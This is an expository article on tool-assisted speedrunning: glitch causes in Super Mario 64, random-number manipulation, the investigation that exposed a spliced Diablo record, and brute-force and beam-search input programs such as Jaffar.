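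These figures describe the glitches listed on a fan wiki, which may not be typical of the faults in the programs. The researchers inferred causes from what happens on screen and chose not to read the reconstructed code. Some of the contrast between *Super Mario 64* and the other three games may arise because different people made the first classifications, although the team later agreed on a common scheme.

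### What the code of *Super Mario 64* revealed

Fans have fully decompiled *Super Mario 64*, so a reader can often find the cause of a glitch in the code. The game stores Mario's position as a floating-point number but converts it to a 16-bit integer to check for collisions. These integers range from −32,768 to 32,767, and numbers outside that range wrap around. At position 65,636, the game therefore tests for a floor at 65,636 − 65,536 = 100. As a result, every level has invisible copies of its floors at intervals of 65,536 units, which players call parallel universes. Mario needs enormous speed to reach them, and *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* says it takes 12 hours to build up. Players who try to finish the game with as few button presses as possible accept this delay.

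The code also limits movement. According to nim, a regular in a TASVideos thread, Mario can nominally face 65,536 directions, but the game rounds them to multiples of 16 when it calculates movement, which leaves 4,096. The control stick can't reach all of those on a given frame unless the player turns the camera. A search can therefore leave out most of the apparent choices without losing anything.

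Reading code can reveal a fault before anyone has seen its effects. A poster in the same discussion quoted a programmer who had found in the code that the sound option on the file-selection screen could write to a wrong address if one stored value was too large. The programmer thought this might allow players to disable some instructions. nim examined three versions of the game and disagreed, concluding that the write could probably crash the game or corrupt some graphics at most, and that the code containing it leaves memory when the player exits the menu.

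It is harder to predict how a large number of ordinary rules will combine. Players kept discovering tricks after the decompilation, including a new place to pass through a wall in the level Dire, Dire Docks. GamesRadar's *After 27 years, a Super Mario 64 speedrunner has proven you can* reports that a player called PaLiX finally collected an "impossible" extra life and survived. The relevant code had been readable for years, but somebody still had to find the right sequence of movements.

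### The upwarp in Tick Tock Clock

On 21 September 2013, a speedrunner called DOTA_Teabag was racing an opponent through *Super Mario 64* when Mario shot up past the ceiling above him as he landed on a platform in the level Tick Tock Clock. *The Biggest Myth in Speedrunning History* (LunaticJ, 2024) explains why this puzzled experts. In the upward warp they knew best, Mario jumps into the edge of a ceiling beneath a higher one that he can hang from. Tick Tock Clock has no such ceiling, and Mario wasn't jumping.

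In 2015 pannenkoek2012, known for finishing levels with as few presses of the A button as possible, offered $1,000 for an input file that reproduced the upwarp. Ukikipedia's *List of unsolved glitches* still includes the upwarp, describing it as documented once and possibly related to hardware.

pannenkoek2012 did find a small change in memory that causes something very similar. Hackaday's *Cosmic Ray Flips Bit, Assists Mario 64 Speedrunner* (2021) gives the stored height before and after as C5837800 and C4837800. As floating-point numbers, these are −4,207 and −1,051.75. They differ in one bit, which belongs to the exponent, so changing it from 1 to 0 divides the height by four. Because the height is negative, Mario rises by about 3,155 units. The result resembled the video but didn't match it exactly.

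On TASVideos, nim and others argued that no sequence of inputs could have caused the upwarp. A working processor does only what its instructions specify, and the decompiled code accounts for those instructions. To rise that far in one frame through normal movement, Mario would have needed a speed of about 2,000, and the code offers no known way to get it. Another poster added that the game checks movement in smaller steps within each frame and would have stopped him. The remaining possibility was a write to the wrong address, but nim said that no code in the game could overwrite Mario's height that way. People had spent hundreds of hours searching the code for a cause of the upwarp, and thousands more reading it for other reasons.

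Ramzi, a programmer in the thread, was not convinced. Ramzi argued that even short programs can surprise the people who wrote them, and that nobody would predict the moving patterns in Conway's Game of Life from its few rules. Ramzi also asked how anyone knew that a single bit had flipped. Subtracting one from the height's first byte, C5, also gives C4, and an ordinary instruction can do that. IFLScience's *Radiation From Space May Have Helped A Super Mario Speedrunner Save Time* reports that pannenkoek2012 had made the same point, that some part of the game might treat the height as an integer and reduce it.

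Ramzi was right that this isn't a proof. The claim that no faulty write can reach the height depends on people having read more than 600,000 lines without missing one, and the game does contain faulty writes, as the sound menu shows. A proof would have to cover every state the game can reach. Still, people with a strong reason to find the upwarp have spent a great many hours reading the code, which makes an explanation from inputs alone unlikely.

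Attempts to recreate the inputs add little to this. IFLScience reports that people had copied them frame by frame, but posters in the thread could point to only about 50 copied frames out of 300, from before Mario could move freely. After that, differences in the control stick can have effects smaller than a pixel, which a blurry video doesn't show. Trying every possible sequence is hopeless because nine seconds of this game is about 270 frames, and even two choices per frame would give around 10⁸¹ sequences.

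Some evidence supports a hardware fault. DOTA_Teabag sometimes had to tilt the cartridge to make the game start. A TAS author later bought the console and cartridge, found them in somewhat poor condition, and couldn't reproduce the upwarp. In 2020 a moving bar in the same level jumped downwards on another speedrunner's console. Experts recreated that jump by flipping one bit, and the jump happened again on the same console, which suggests a defect. nim suggested that the upwarp happened because an electrical disturbance corrupted animation data as the console read it from the cartridge.

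No specific evidence supports the popular explanation, a cosmic ray. LunaticJ traces it to YouTube comments and to a 2020 article that called it confirmed. Hackaday presented it as the leading theory, and *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* repeated it. LunaticJ makes a different mistake about a drop of roughly 900 units in another level, ruling out a flipped bit because 900 isn't close enough to a power of two. That reasoning works for an integer, but flipping an exponent bit in a floating-point number multiplies or divides the value, so the change need not be a power of two, and pannenkoek2012's figure of 3,155 units isn't one either.

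Working hardware can also affect how a game behaves. According to NESdev's *Game Bugs*, *Gimmick!* checks for corrupted controller readings in a way that works only on certain models of the console. On other models, it accepts some bad readings, and the game may pause when the player is only holding Up. Someone reading the game's code would see the check but would need to know the console's circuits to realize that it sometimes fails.

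## Controlling random numbers through the timing of inputs

Seemingly random events in a console game, such as a rare item or a critical hit, normally come from a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG), a fixed rule that turns one number into the next. The current number is stored in memory, so it is part of the state s(t) and depends on the player's inputs. An author can't change the rule but can change which number the game has reached when it determines an outcome. Speedrunners call this luck manipulation, and Jaffray's failed dashes in *Celeste Classic* were an example.

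### How a game makes its numbers

Many games use a linear congruential generator:

x′ = (ax + c) mod m

Here x is the current number, x′ is the next one, and "mod m" means the remainder after dividing by m. In *Pokémon Emerald*, according to an author's notes at TASVideos, a is 1,103,515,245, c is 24,691 and m is 2³². If m is a power of two and a and c are odd, the results alternate between odd and even, so a game that used the last binary digit as a coin toss would get heads and tails in turn. *Emerald* avoids this by using only the upper 16 of the number's 32 bits.

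A shift register needs no multiplication, which suits a processor like the NES's that has no instruction for it. Each step moves all the bits one place to the right, drops the last one, and fills the gap on the left with a combination of some of the old bits. A four-bit version is

x′ = ⌊x/2⌋ + 8 × ((x + ⌊x/2⌋) mod 2)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Starting from 1, it goes through 8, 4, 2, 9, 12, 6, 11, 5, 10, 13, 14, 15, 7 and 3 before it returns to 1. It never reaches 0, and if it started there it would never leave.

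Games get the starting number, or seed, from different places. The first *Pokémon* games set theirs to zero when the console starts, according to Glitch City's *Luck manipulation (Generation I)*. *Emerald* takes its seed from a very fast timer that runs while the player enters a name, so extra button presses on that screen can change it. Other games use the clock, a counter that runs during the menus, or the player's button presses. *Blades of Steel* uses uninitialized memory, and *Site policy regarding Alternative RAM stats on Power-up* notes that its opening sequence therefore varies.

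Games also differ in when they draw, or take the next random number. A guide at TASVideos gives examples. *Shining Force 2* draws by the frame, so the player has to wait for a good number. In the first *Shining Force*, button presses change the number, and almost any result is possible. *Dragon Warrior* uses the processor time left over in each frame. *Chrono Trigger* draws only when it needs a number, so the player has to trigger a draw to change the next result. *Castlevania: Dawn of Sorrow* also works this way, and making the hero grunt is enough because the game picks the sound at random (*How exactly does Luck Manipulation work?*). Many games mix these methods. *Emerald* draws once per frame while the player walks around and twice per frame in battle, with extra draws whenever a bystander turns.

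### A toy example

Take the generator x′ = (5x + 3) mod 16, and suppose x is 7 when the player reaches a treasure chest. The game draws once per frame, and the chest holds a rare item if x is 0 when the player opens it. The numbers run

7 → 6 → 1 → 8 → 11 → 10 → 5 → 12 → 15 → 14 → 9 → 0

so the player has to wait 11 frames.

Suppose that each swing of the hero's sword uses one extra draw. If the player swings on five of the next six frames, the game makes 6 + 5 = 11 draws and the item is available five frames sooner. Swinging on all six would use 12 draws and take x past 0 to 3, and the next 0 would be another 15 draws away.

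The same problem came up in a TAS of *Diablo*, a 1997 computer game with random dungeons. In *Submission #9396*, staphen, AJenbo and colleagues (2024) used up draws by splitting piles of gold, because the game gives each new pile a random identification number. On the eighth level they needed to use up seven draws but had time to split off only six piles. They waited one frame instead, and some bats that had just noticed the hero used all seven draws.

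An author who doesn't know the generator's current value can treat each frame as an independent draw with probability p of success. The chance of exactly k failures before the first success is (1 − p)ᵏp, and the average number of failures is

(1 − p)/p

What *Pokémon* players call a "crit max" is a critical hit (1 in 16) that also does the maximum damage (1 in 16), so p = 1/256 and the average wait is 255 frames, or about 4¼ seconds. Half the time the wait is 177 frames or less, but one time in twenty it is longer than about 765.

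Draws from a real generator aren't independent. The formula gives an average wait of 15 frames for p = 1/16, but the toy generator produces each of its 16 values once before repeating, so the wait can't exceed 15 frames and averages 7.5. For a generator with 2³² values, the formula is usually a good approximation.

### Getting the number one wants

The simplest method is to load a savestate, wait one frame longer than on the previous attempt and check the result. A TASVideos guide to luck manipulation gives the example of *Darkwing Duck*, where each extra frame of delay changes the item that drops. It also describes a run of *Dragon Warrior* in which the hero avoids every unwanted battle by stopping for a frame or two between steps. In the remaining battles, the player scrolls through the menu until reaching a frame on which the attack will be a critical hit.

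Waiting can change a random outcome only before the game has determined it. In *Pokémon*, an item called Quick Claw sometimes lets the slower creature move first. The game determines whether the item will work before the battle menu appears, so trying different delays in the menu will never change the result.

The length of the delay also depends on where the author can wait. Suppose a run needs three events in quick succession, each with a chance of 1 in 16. If the author can wait only before the first event, the chance of getting all three is 1 in 4,096, and by the formula above the average wait is 4,095 frames, more than a minute. If the author can wait before each event separately, the average total wait is 3 × 15 = 45 frames.

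For rarer combinations, authors copy the generator into their own program and run it outside the game. In *Question on luck manipulation*, Flack doubted that anyone could have made the *Dragon Warrior* run by trial and error. A poster replied that Acmlm, who made an earlier version, had written a program to simulate the battles. The same poster believed that nearly every other run on the site at the time was pure trial and error.

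*Submission #10103* (FractalFusion, 2025) describes a much larger simulation, for a run that finishes *Pokémon Sapphire* in 22 minutes 5 seconds by corrupting memory. The glitch requires a certain pair of bytes in a block of data that the game fills partly at random, and this pair appears in about one game in 2,780. It also requires another pair in the random identification numbers of a captured creature, here an Abra. FractalFusion also wanted a strong Treecko for the early battles, with one particular nature out of 25 and limits on five hidden values that each range from 0 to 31. If all these values are equally likely and independent, about one Treecko in 4,700 qualifies.

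All of this comes from one sequence of draws. FractalFusion's program searched for a seed, and positions in the sequence it produces, that would make everything work with little waiting. It found a solution with seed 16026: the game creates the player's identification number at draw 2,561, the Treecko at draw 9,528 and the Abra at draw 80,200. Setting the date and time to 1 July 2010, 17:52, produces that seed.

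The remaining task was to reach draw 80,200 in as few frames as possible. Running past a trainer who turns at random uses an extra draw on each of eight frames, so FractalFusion's character runs near such trainers. Playing as the boy is normally faster, but FractalFusion plays as the girl because doing so required less waiting with this seed.

When the seed isn't known in advance, a program can work out the inputs after the game has started. A TASVideos project for *Final Fantasy* can build a run for any starting contents of the cartridge's save memory, and *TAS bot at AGDQ 2015* mentions a web page that lets a player find the generator's state.

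A search can also start from the wanted result and work backwards. The toy generator in reverse is

x = 13(x′ − 3) mod 16

because 5 × 13 = 65, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 16. Starting from 0, this gives 9, 14, 15 and so on, the earlier list from its end. An author who wants a 0 at a certain draw can therefore calculate what x must be at any earlier one. The TASVideos guide considers this of limited use, since authors can reload a savestate. Reversal is more useful to someone who has only a video of a game and wants to know how it began, and the clearest documented case is an investigation of a *Diablo* record.

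### Why one early change affects all later luck

Suppose the author of the toy run finds a way to reach the chest one frame sooner. With the same inputs from there on, the player now opens it after 10 draws, when x is 9, and gets nothing. The order of the numbers hasn't changed, but each later event gets the number before the one it got previously. An enemy that used to stand still may now turn, which can use another draw. After that, the two versions are no longer one number apart.

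An author may therefore lose time in one place to keep good luck elsewhere. FractalFusion talks to a character called Steven from the side, which takes one frame longer than talking from the front, because the Abra then appears sooner.

ulillillia's runs of the DOS game *Zeliard* depend heavily on luck of this kind. The notes at TASVideos to the first version, made in August 2026, put better random numbers at the top of a list of possible improvements. The boss of area 3 could fire more darts, the boss of area 4 could refrain from jumping, and an enemy in area 7 could shoot immediately. If the game's generator carries on from one area to the next, ulillillia can't fix these one at a time and keep the rest of the file, because a shorter fight in area 3 would change the luck in areas 4 and 7. The October version, which ulillillia (2026), in *Submission #10771*, describes, is 40 seconds faster.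 It has another complication: the game is designed for 60 frames per second and the emulator's clock runs at about 70, so the timing of inputs wasn't always consistent.

The work grows quickly when the author also has to compare choices. In *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles III*, killing one of two players at the right moment reduces the number of enemies. feos, an administrator at TASVideos, called the game "insanely tedious" because an author has to get favorable random results with one turtle, then start over and test another.

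### The *Diablo* record

In January 2009 Maciej Maselewski, known as Groobo, finished *Diablo* in 3 minutes 12 seconds. It was a segmented run, recorded in 27 pieces. Speed Demos Archive (SDA), a site for speedrun records, published it, and Guinness World Records listed it. Few people tried to beat the time. In January 2024 a live player called Funkmastermp asked Allan Cecil, who leads the TASBot community, to help make a TAS of the game. Their team used Groobo's route as a model and began to notice inconsistencies. Cecil and Brown describe the team's findings in *Analysis of Groobo's Diablo WR Speedrun*.

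*Diablo* takes the time in seconds when the player starts a new game and uses it as the seed for

x′ = (22,695,477x + 1) mod 2³²

Sixteen consecutive draws then become the seeds of the 16 dungeon levels. The game treats each draw as a signed number and stores its absolute value in the save file, so reloading can't change the layout of any level. The program accepts only dates from the start of 1970 to the end of 2038, which allows 2,177,452,800 different games.

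The team could generate all of them. To look for a match with the video, they checked the distance between the stairs into each level and the stairs out. In the video this distance is very short on all of the first nine levels: seven tiles on levels 1 to 4, five on levels 5 to 8, and three on level 9. Over several weeks they searched every start time, as well as seeds that correspond to invalid dates, and found no game with this sequence of distances.

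Next they looked for the source of each level separately. They pieced together stills from the video, copied the visible tiles into a level editor, and had a program compare them with the generated levels. The positions of monsters and objects then helped identify the game. They found an exact match for 13 of the 16 levels, in games that Groobo had started between 22 and 24 December 2008. Only levels 7 and 8 came from the same game, so the video combined at least 13 games.

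With the formula, a reader can check part of this by hand. Level 7 has the seed 894,816,128. The next draw gives 2,734,486,913, which the game reads as −1,560,480,383. Dropping the minus sign gives the seed the team found for level 8. Levels 10 and 11 fail the same check. The seed of level 10 is 1,375,523,899, and because the original draw may have been negative, the next seed could be either 641,734,088 or 641,734,090. Level 11 in the video has 651,290,160, which matches neither. In general, two levels are enough to show whether they could belong to one game and, if so, to work backwards to the second in which it started.

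Levels 3 and 4 didn't exactly match any game. The layout of level 9 exists, but only two seeds put the monsters near its entrance where they stand in the video, and those seeds are for dates in 2056 and 2074 that the game doesn't accept. One of these monsters drops Naj's Puzzler, a staff that lets the hero teleport, but the team found no game with this layout in which the monster could drop it. Levels 3, 4 and 9 are the only dungeon levels where Groobo picks up equipment.

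Other evidence didn't depend on the seed search. The title screen is from version 1.09 of the game, but the main menu is from version 1.00. A ring also disappears from the hero's inventory and later comes back.

The team also recreated the final fight from the seed of level 16, so that the monsters would receive the same random numbers as in the video. The monsters behaved as they had in the video for a second and a half and then made different decisions, apparently because Groobo's fireballs did more damage in the video. The recreation matched the whole video only after the team raised the fireballs' damage from 38–91 to 78–129. A level 26 hero would do that much damage, but the magic power shown on screen fits level 12.

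Groobo replied that the run had always been "a segmented/spliced run" and that each floor used a separate save file. Separate saves explain most of the impossible dungeon, since levels from separate games can come in any order, but they don't explain level 9 or the fireballs. PC Gamer's *diablo speedrun sleuths proved its 15 year world record was fake* objects that they don't account for the dungeon either. Groobo's explanation also concedes that the run was spliced. SDA's rules at the time described segments as a way to save a game and continue it later, which Cecil and Brown take to mean a single game. Groobo admitted using a program that edits heroes, but said this was only for research and not in any recorded segment.

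SDA removed all of Groobo's *Diablo* runs on 10 September 2024 and offered to reverse the decision if Groobo could provide something concrete. Guinness said it had passed the matter to its records team, and the records were still on its site when Cecil and Brown last updated their account.

A search like this can prove that something never happens, which no number of failed attempts by players could do. Funkmastermp had played for years without seeing such a convenient dungeon, but that only made it look improbable. The proof assumes that the team understood the level generator and read the video correctly. The stairs are a good test because their distances are easy to see. Identifying a particular game is more error-prone. The team at first gave the wrong seed for level 16, after choosing between two that matched the visible tiles, and corrected it while recreating the fight.

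The number of seeds also has to be small enough to search. About two billion is manageable. But the stock of *Diablo*'s shops depends on both the date and the number of milliseconds since the computer started, so ruling out a particular set of goods would take a much larger search.

The search rules out Groobo's sequence of levels but doesn't rule out a time of 3:12. staphen and colleagues used the same tools to choose a favourable dungeon for their TAS, then set the computer's clock so the game would start at 21:09:04 on 17 February 1994. Their run stays in that one game and takes 1 minute 46 seconds by SDA's timing. Live players adopted the same seed, and the fastest of them, xavier_sp, finished in 4:36 by SDA's modern timing method. staphen and colleagues list other seeds among their possible improvements, because the dungeon with the shortest walks isn't necessarily the one a player can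 finish fastest.

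## Search programs that try inputs automatically

A search program automates the loop of loading a savestate, trying some inputs and comparing the results. It can make far more attempts than a person, but the number of possible inputs grows so fast that speed alone doesn't help much. Suppose a program controls one button for 30 frames, or half a second. There are 2³⁰ sequences, about 1.07 billion, and testing them all at twenty attempts per second would take about 20 months. If the author knows that the trick needs at most one press, of any length, there are far fewer sequences to test. The press can begin on any frame and end on that frame or a later one, which gives 30 × 31 / 2 = 465 possibilities, plus one for never pressing the button. Testing those 466 sequences takes less than half a minute.

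This growth is easy to underestimate. In *Lua Brute Force Bot*, a thread at TASVideos, BadPotato proposed trying every combination of buttons on a PlayStation controller from the moment the console is turned on, and thought a long game might take some weeks. Another poster, marzojr, calculated that 16 buttons allow about 10²⁸⁹ sequences in a single second of play. At a billion sequences per second, a program would need more than 10²⁷² years to try them all.

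### Trying every timing of a planned move

*Brute-force script for short, well-defined goals*, by Bobo the King, provides a script for cases where the user already has a good idea of which buttons to press. The user lists the presses and releases in order and gives a range of frames for each, which can depend on an earlier press. The user also picks a value in memory to maximize, minimize or bring to a target. The script saves a state, tries every combination of timings, reloading after each one, and then plays the best.

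As an example, Bobo the King pretends that nobody knows how to make Mario jump off a wall in *Super Mario Bros.* The script looks for inputs that minimize Mario's vertical position on frame 90. The game measures this position from the top of the screen, so a smaller number means Mario is higher. An ordinary running jump gets him to a position of 93.

| Event | Frames allowed | Choices |
|---|---|---|
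| Hold left and B | From the start | 1 |
| Press A | 18 to 32 | 15 |
| Release A | 18 to 30 frames after pressing it | 13 |
| Press A again | 59 to 62 | 4 |

This makes 15 × 13 × 4 = 780 attempts, which would take about 20 minutes at normal speed or a minute or two at the emulator's maximum speed. The best attempt gets Mario to 13. If the script could press or release A freely on each of the 90 frames, there would be 2⁹⁰ sequences, or about 10²⁷.

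Most of this reduction came from a few manual tests. Bobo the King had found that Mario needs a run-up of about 20 frames and hits the wall around frame 59. The search is exhaustive only within the table, so it would miss a wall jump that needed a third press of A. Bobo the King suggests that the script could have helped NxCy and Baxter, who had to redo much of their TAS of *Yoshi's Island* when wall jumps were discovered in that game. But they would first have had to suspect that wall jumps were possible. The method also doesn't suit tasks with an unknown number of presses. A user called r57shell wanted to move a character to an exact position by pressing left and right any number of times, and concluded that the search would run for centuries.

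r57shell also pointed out some wasted work. Attempts that differ only in the second press of A are identical for the first 59 frames, but the script replays those frames every time. An extra savestate at frame 59 would avoid nearly half of the emulation in the example. This helps only if saving is fast, however. ntclark, who wrote a search program for *Super Punch-Out!!*, saved a state before every new input and regretted it because each save went to disk.

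ntclark's program used branch and bound, a method that abandons a partial sequence as soon as it can't beat the best complete one. Say the best known fight takes 600 frames and the current attempt has used 500. If the opponent can't possibly lose within the next 100 frames, the program can give up on every continuation at once and still be sure of finding the best fight. The difficulty is in knowing what is impossible. As marzojr noted, an author might take ten times as long as usual over one stretch of a level in order to skip the rest of it. A program that abandoned slow attempts by a rule of thumb would never find that route.

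### Random input with retries

BizHawk comes with a tool called BasicBot that presses buttons at random. The user sets a probability for each button and chooses a memory value to optimize. In *How can I use Basic Bot effectively?*, ShilohPell complained that the bot still hadn't jumped over a low wall after hours and hundreds of thousands of attempts.

The likely reason is that a high jump requires holding A for many frames in a row. If a program has an independent 50% chance of pressing A on each frame, it holds A for 20 given frames about once in a million attempts. At 15%, the chance is about 3 in 10¹⁷. Raising the probability to 95% makes long presses common, but the program then rarely releases the button at the right moment. Bobo the King estimated in the same thread that BasicBot is useful for perhaps ten frames of input. Other posters recommended it for luck manipulation, where the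 character doesn't have to do anything difficult.

A programmer can improve the odds by generating inputs that look more like play. In *Programming a brute-force bot (that's useful for a TAS)*, Yliluoma describes a program that made an enemy in *Rockman* (*Mega Man* outside Japan) drop a weapon refill. The program mostly moved the hero to the right, held the jump button for several frames at a time, and fired at most two extra shots. It restarted if the hero fell into a pit or took damage, if the enemy dropped the wrong item or dropped the refill out of reach, or if 50 frames passed. It made around twenty attempts per second. Yliluoma warns that a program built on a mistaken idea of how to reach the goal won't reach it.

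Savestates make random input useful for much longer sections of a game. Suppose a level needs 20 jumps and a random jump succeeds one time in ten. A program that restarts the level after every failure needs about 10²⁰ attempts at the level on average, while one that saves after each successful landing and reloads after each failure needs only about 200 attempted jumps.

HappyLee used this method to complete all of *Super Mario Bros.* without warp zones, with a program named SMBbot. HappyLee called it an "artificial idiot" because it doesn't read the level or learn from its attempts. It saves a state whenever Mario lands, makes him jump at random moments, and reloads if he dies or bumps into a wall. Each savestate normally gets ten chances. HappyLee planned for the program to calculate routes and jumps, and wrote the random jumping only as a first test, but the test version got through all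 of World 1.

The program couldn't get past the high wall in level 2-1, so HappyLee added a rule letting Mario touch a wall after bumping into it more than 99 times. Later rules made the program save every two seconds in water, because Mario doesn't land there. After 1,000 deaths without progress, it returns to a safer state, usually the start of the level. It also detects when Mario has taken a wrong path in the castle mazes and been sent back, and it records some of the pipes in level 8-4 that lead nowhere.

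HappyLee ran SMBbot 20 times and got finishing times between 19:25.25 and 19:35.18. The runs took an average of 11,173 retries and 6 minutes 36 seconds of computing. The fastest file desynced in level 8-4, so HappyLee submitted the second fastest, which finishes in 19:26.35 and took 7,416 retries and 4 minutes 49 seconds to produce. The best live players are faster, and the TAS that HappyLee and Mars608 had made for the same category is faster still. SMBbot keeps the first landing that Mario survives and never checks whether he could have got there sooner.

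HappyLee concluded that a program that doesn't know where it is can complete the game. The program does jump without knowing where it is, but its rules for mazes, pipes and water contain a good deal of HappyLee's own knowledge. One poster compared SMBbot to the chess computer Deep Blue, which also combined human knowledge with brute force. Others listed earlier program-made runs of games including *Flappy Bird* and *Pac-Man*. HappyLee replied that some of those runs repeat a loop for hours and others were only partly automatic.

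### Mutating a finished run

A program can also start from a complete input file and make small changes to it. marzojr proposed a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

1. Make 100 to 200 copies of a file that finishes the level.
2. In each copy, occasionally change, delete or duplicate a range of inputs.
3. Play every copy and rank it, for example by whether it finishes and how soon.
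4. Keep the best 20 to 40, copy those with new changes, and repeat.

marzojr expected this to find solutions that are good but not perfect, and perhaps odd tricks that nobody would think of trying. An objection in the thread was that most mutated files wouldn't finish at all. The old inputs rarely still fit after an early change, so a copy with a useful new trick in the first level may die in the second and drop out. Another poster therefore suggested using the method only up to the next waypoint, with 200 sequences over 10,000 rounds. That is two million attempts for a short passage, but the ranking can then reward progress towards the waypoint.

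Sarah Jamie Lewis's *nesfuzz* (2021) applies a similar idea from software testing. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs to provoke errors, and nesfuzz does this to NES games, starting from an existing TAS. (This is a different Lewis from the one who decompiled *Snowboard Kids 2*.)

Such a search can look for glitches instead of faster times. A poster called Potato Stomper suggested having a program jump at the flagpole in *Super Mario Bros.* thousands of times with slight differences and report whenever the flag failed to come down or the screen went black too early. The poster guessed that this would have revealed the flagpole glitch sooner. The search wouldn't require knowing about the glitch in advance, but somebody would still have to choose the flagpole and define what normally happens there.

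### Removing duplicates

Breadth-first search explores possible inputs one frame at a time. The program tries every allowed input from the starting state, stores the resulting states, then tries every allowed input from each of those, and so on. When two sequences lead to exactly the same state, it keeps only one. This loses nothing, because any continuation of one sequence works equally well after the other. If the program keeps every distinct state, the first frame on which it reaches the goal is the earliest possible.

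Duplicates are very common. *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* measured 103 games that accept between 3 and 18 different inputs per frame. The branching factor, b, is the average number of new states that a program can reach from each state. The study counted every distinct state reachable from the start of a game until the total, s, passed one million on some frame f, and then solved for b in

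s ≈ 1 + b + b² + … + bᶠ

| Game | Inputs per frame | Branching factor |
|---|---|---|
| *Haunted House* | 18 | 7.70 |
| *Boxing* | 18 | 3.92 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 18 | 1.45 |
| *Breakout* | 4 | 1.30 |
| *Seaquest* | 18 | 1.08 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 9 | 1.03 |
| *Freeway* | 3 | 1.02 |

The median branching factor is 1.19, and 79 of the 103 games have a branching factor below 2. In *Seaquest*, 18 inputs give more than a million sequences within five frames, but with a branching factor of 1.08, it takes roughly 150 frames to reach a million different states.

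Games often ignore controller input. *Q\*bert* ignores it while the hero is in the air, and the fire button in *Space Invaders* does nothing until the previous shot is gone. Different inputs can also have the same result. Turning a *Tetris* piece twice clockwise often leaves it in the same position as turning it twice anticlockwise, and many different paddle movements in *Breakout* meet the ball at the same point.

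The counts cover only the opening seconds of each game, and an average can hide a few frames where the choice of input matters a lot. Even with duplicates removed, ten seconds of play at the median branching factor would produce around 10⁴⁶ states.

### Keeping only the most promising states

Beam search deals with this by scoring all the new states after each frame and keeping only the best K.

```
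kept = [start]
seen = {hash(start)}
for frame = 1 to T:
    new = []
    for each state s in kept:
        for each allowed input a:
            load s, hold a, run one frame
            n = the resulting state
            if the hero is dead in n: skip it
            if hash(n) is in seen: skip it
            add hash(n) to seen
            remember that s and a led to n
            if n reaches the goal:
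                return the inputs that led to n
            add n to new
    kept = the K states in new with the highest scores
return "nothing found"
```

The program calculates a short number, called a hash, from each state to detect duplicates without comparing the whole memory.

With four allowed inputs and 60 frames, there are 4⁶⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁶. A beam search that keeps one million states tries four inputs from each, so over 60 frames it emulates at most

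4 × 1,000,000 × 60 = 2.4 × 10⁸ frames

At 1.35 million frames per second this takes three minutes, while trying all the sequences would take about 3 × 10²² years.

The program is guaranteed to find the fastest solution only if there are never more than a million distinct states on a frame, because then it discards none. Otherwise, the fastest solution may pass through a state that ranked too low to keep. In that case, the program returns a slower solution or none, and its output doesn't show that a faster one exists.

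### Jaffar and JaffarPlus

*Jaffar*, the search program behind many recent runs, began with the DOS version of *Prince of Persia* and shares its name with the game's villain. According to SergioMartin86, the user supplies a savestate and a script of rules for solving a level, and the program searches breadth-first on several processor cores at once.

Memory is the main constraint. A complete savestate of this game takes 2,714 bytes, so Jaffar stores only the differences from the starting savestate, at three bytes per difference. It can also record the moves that led to each state, at half a byte per move. The user sets how much memory the stored states may fill, and the rules determine which states to keep when there isn't room for all of them. The hash table is also limited, and in the example settings the program looks for duplicates only among the last 100 game frames. If the prince wanders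 in a circle for longer than that, the program treats his old position as new, which wastes time but doesn't discard anything useful.

eien86 (2021), in *eien86's DOS Prince of Persia in 13:08.53*, used Jaffar on a supercomputer for every level. The program ran an open-source reconstruction of the game instead of emulating a whole computer. It also helped that the game normally runs at only 12 frames per second, so the run contains about 9,000 game frames, compared with more than 47,000 in the emulator's input file. The total was 817,608,423,040 rerecords. By the game's own clock, the run was 27 seconds faster than the live record and 9 seconds faster than the players' best segments added together.

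People had worked out the route over many years, and eien86 used memory debugging to find new skips in levels 4, 7 and 8. The program searched only along the chosen route, refining the prince's movement and finding random numbers that helped him get past guards. eien86 writes that the program proved the route optimal for the first level, which lasts 243 game frames and took 16.6 billion rerecords. That claim can hold only for movements the rules allowed, and only if the program never dropped a state for lack of memory.

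JaffarPlus, the successor, works with several consoles, and its speed depends heavily on the emulator. *quickerNES* is a version of QuickNES, an older NES emulator, adapted for this kind of work. Its first listed goal is performance, and its last is to improve accuracy "if possible". The changes include simpler decoding of the processor's instructions and smaller compiled code that fits better in the computer's fastest memory.

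JaffarPlus, using the older QuickNES emulator on a 64-core processor, explored 1.35 million states per second for a 36-second run, according to *eien86's NES Pac-Man (Tengen) "single level" in 00:36.36*. The search made 78.6 billion rerecords, which would take about 16 hours at that speed. Yliluoma's program for *Rockman* made twenty attempts per second of up to 50 frames each, or at most about 1,000 frames per second.

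### Analog sticks and 3D games

A control stick greatly increases the number of possible inputs. *Super Mario 64* uses nine buttons and a stick with 65,536 nominal positions, so there are 2⁹ × 65,536 = 33,554,432 inputs per frame. A beam search that tried all of them from a million states would have to emulate 3.4 × 10¹³ frames to advance the game by one frame. The game rounds Mario's direction, so many stick positions have the same effect, but thousands of different choices remain. A simple solution is a script that takes a direction from the author and searches for stick positions that keep Mario moving that way.

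Search programs can also choose from inputs that people use. Zhan, Aytemiz and Smith (2019), in *Taking the Scenic Route*, used the BizHawk emulator to test programs that explore games for consoles from the Atari 2600 to the Nintendo 64. They recorded themselves playing a few games on each console, and their programs selected controller inputs from those recordings and held each one for half a second. The simplest program selected inputs at random, and it sometimes pressed Start so rarely that the game timed out and began its own demonstration.

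A better method, the rapidly-exploring random tree, comes from robotics. A neural network reduces each screenshot to 256 numbers, which are treated as a point in a space where similar moments in the game lie close together. The program picks a random point in this space, finds the savestate nearest to it and tries an input from there. Random points often fall in empty regions, so the tree keeps spreading into parts of the game it hasn't reached. Zhan and colleagues found that such methods can explore about as effectively as human players in the same amount of time. But their goal was to see as much of a game as possible, and their program held each input for half a second. That is far too coarse for something like the flagpole glitch, which depends on the timing of a single frame.

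### How searches go wrong

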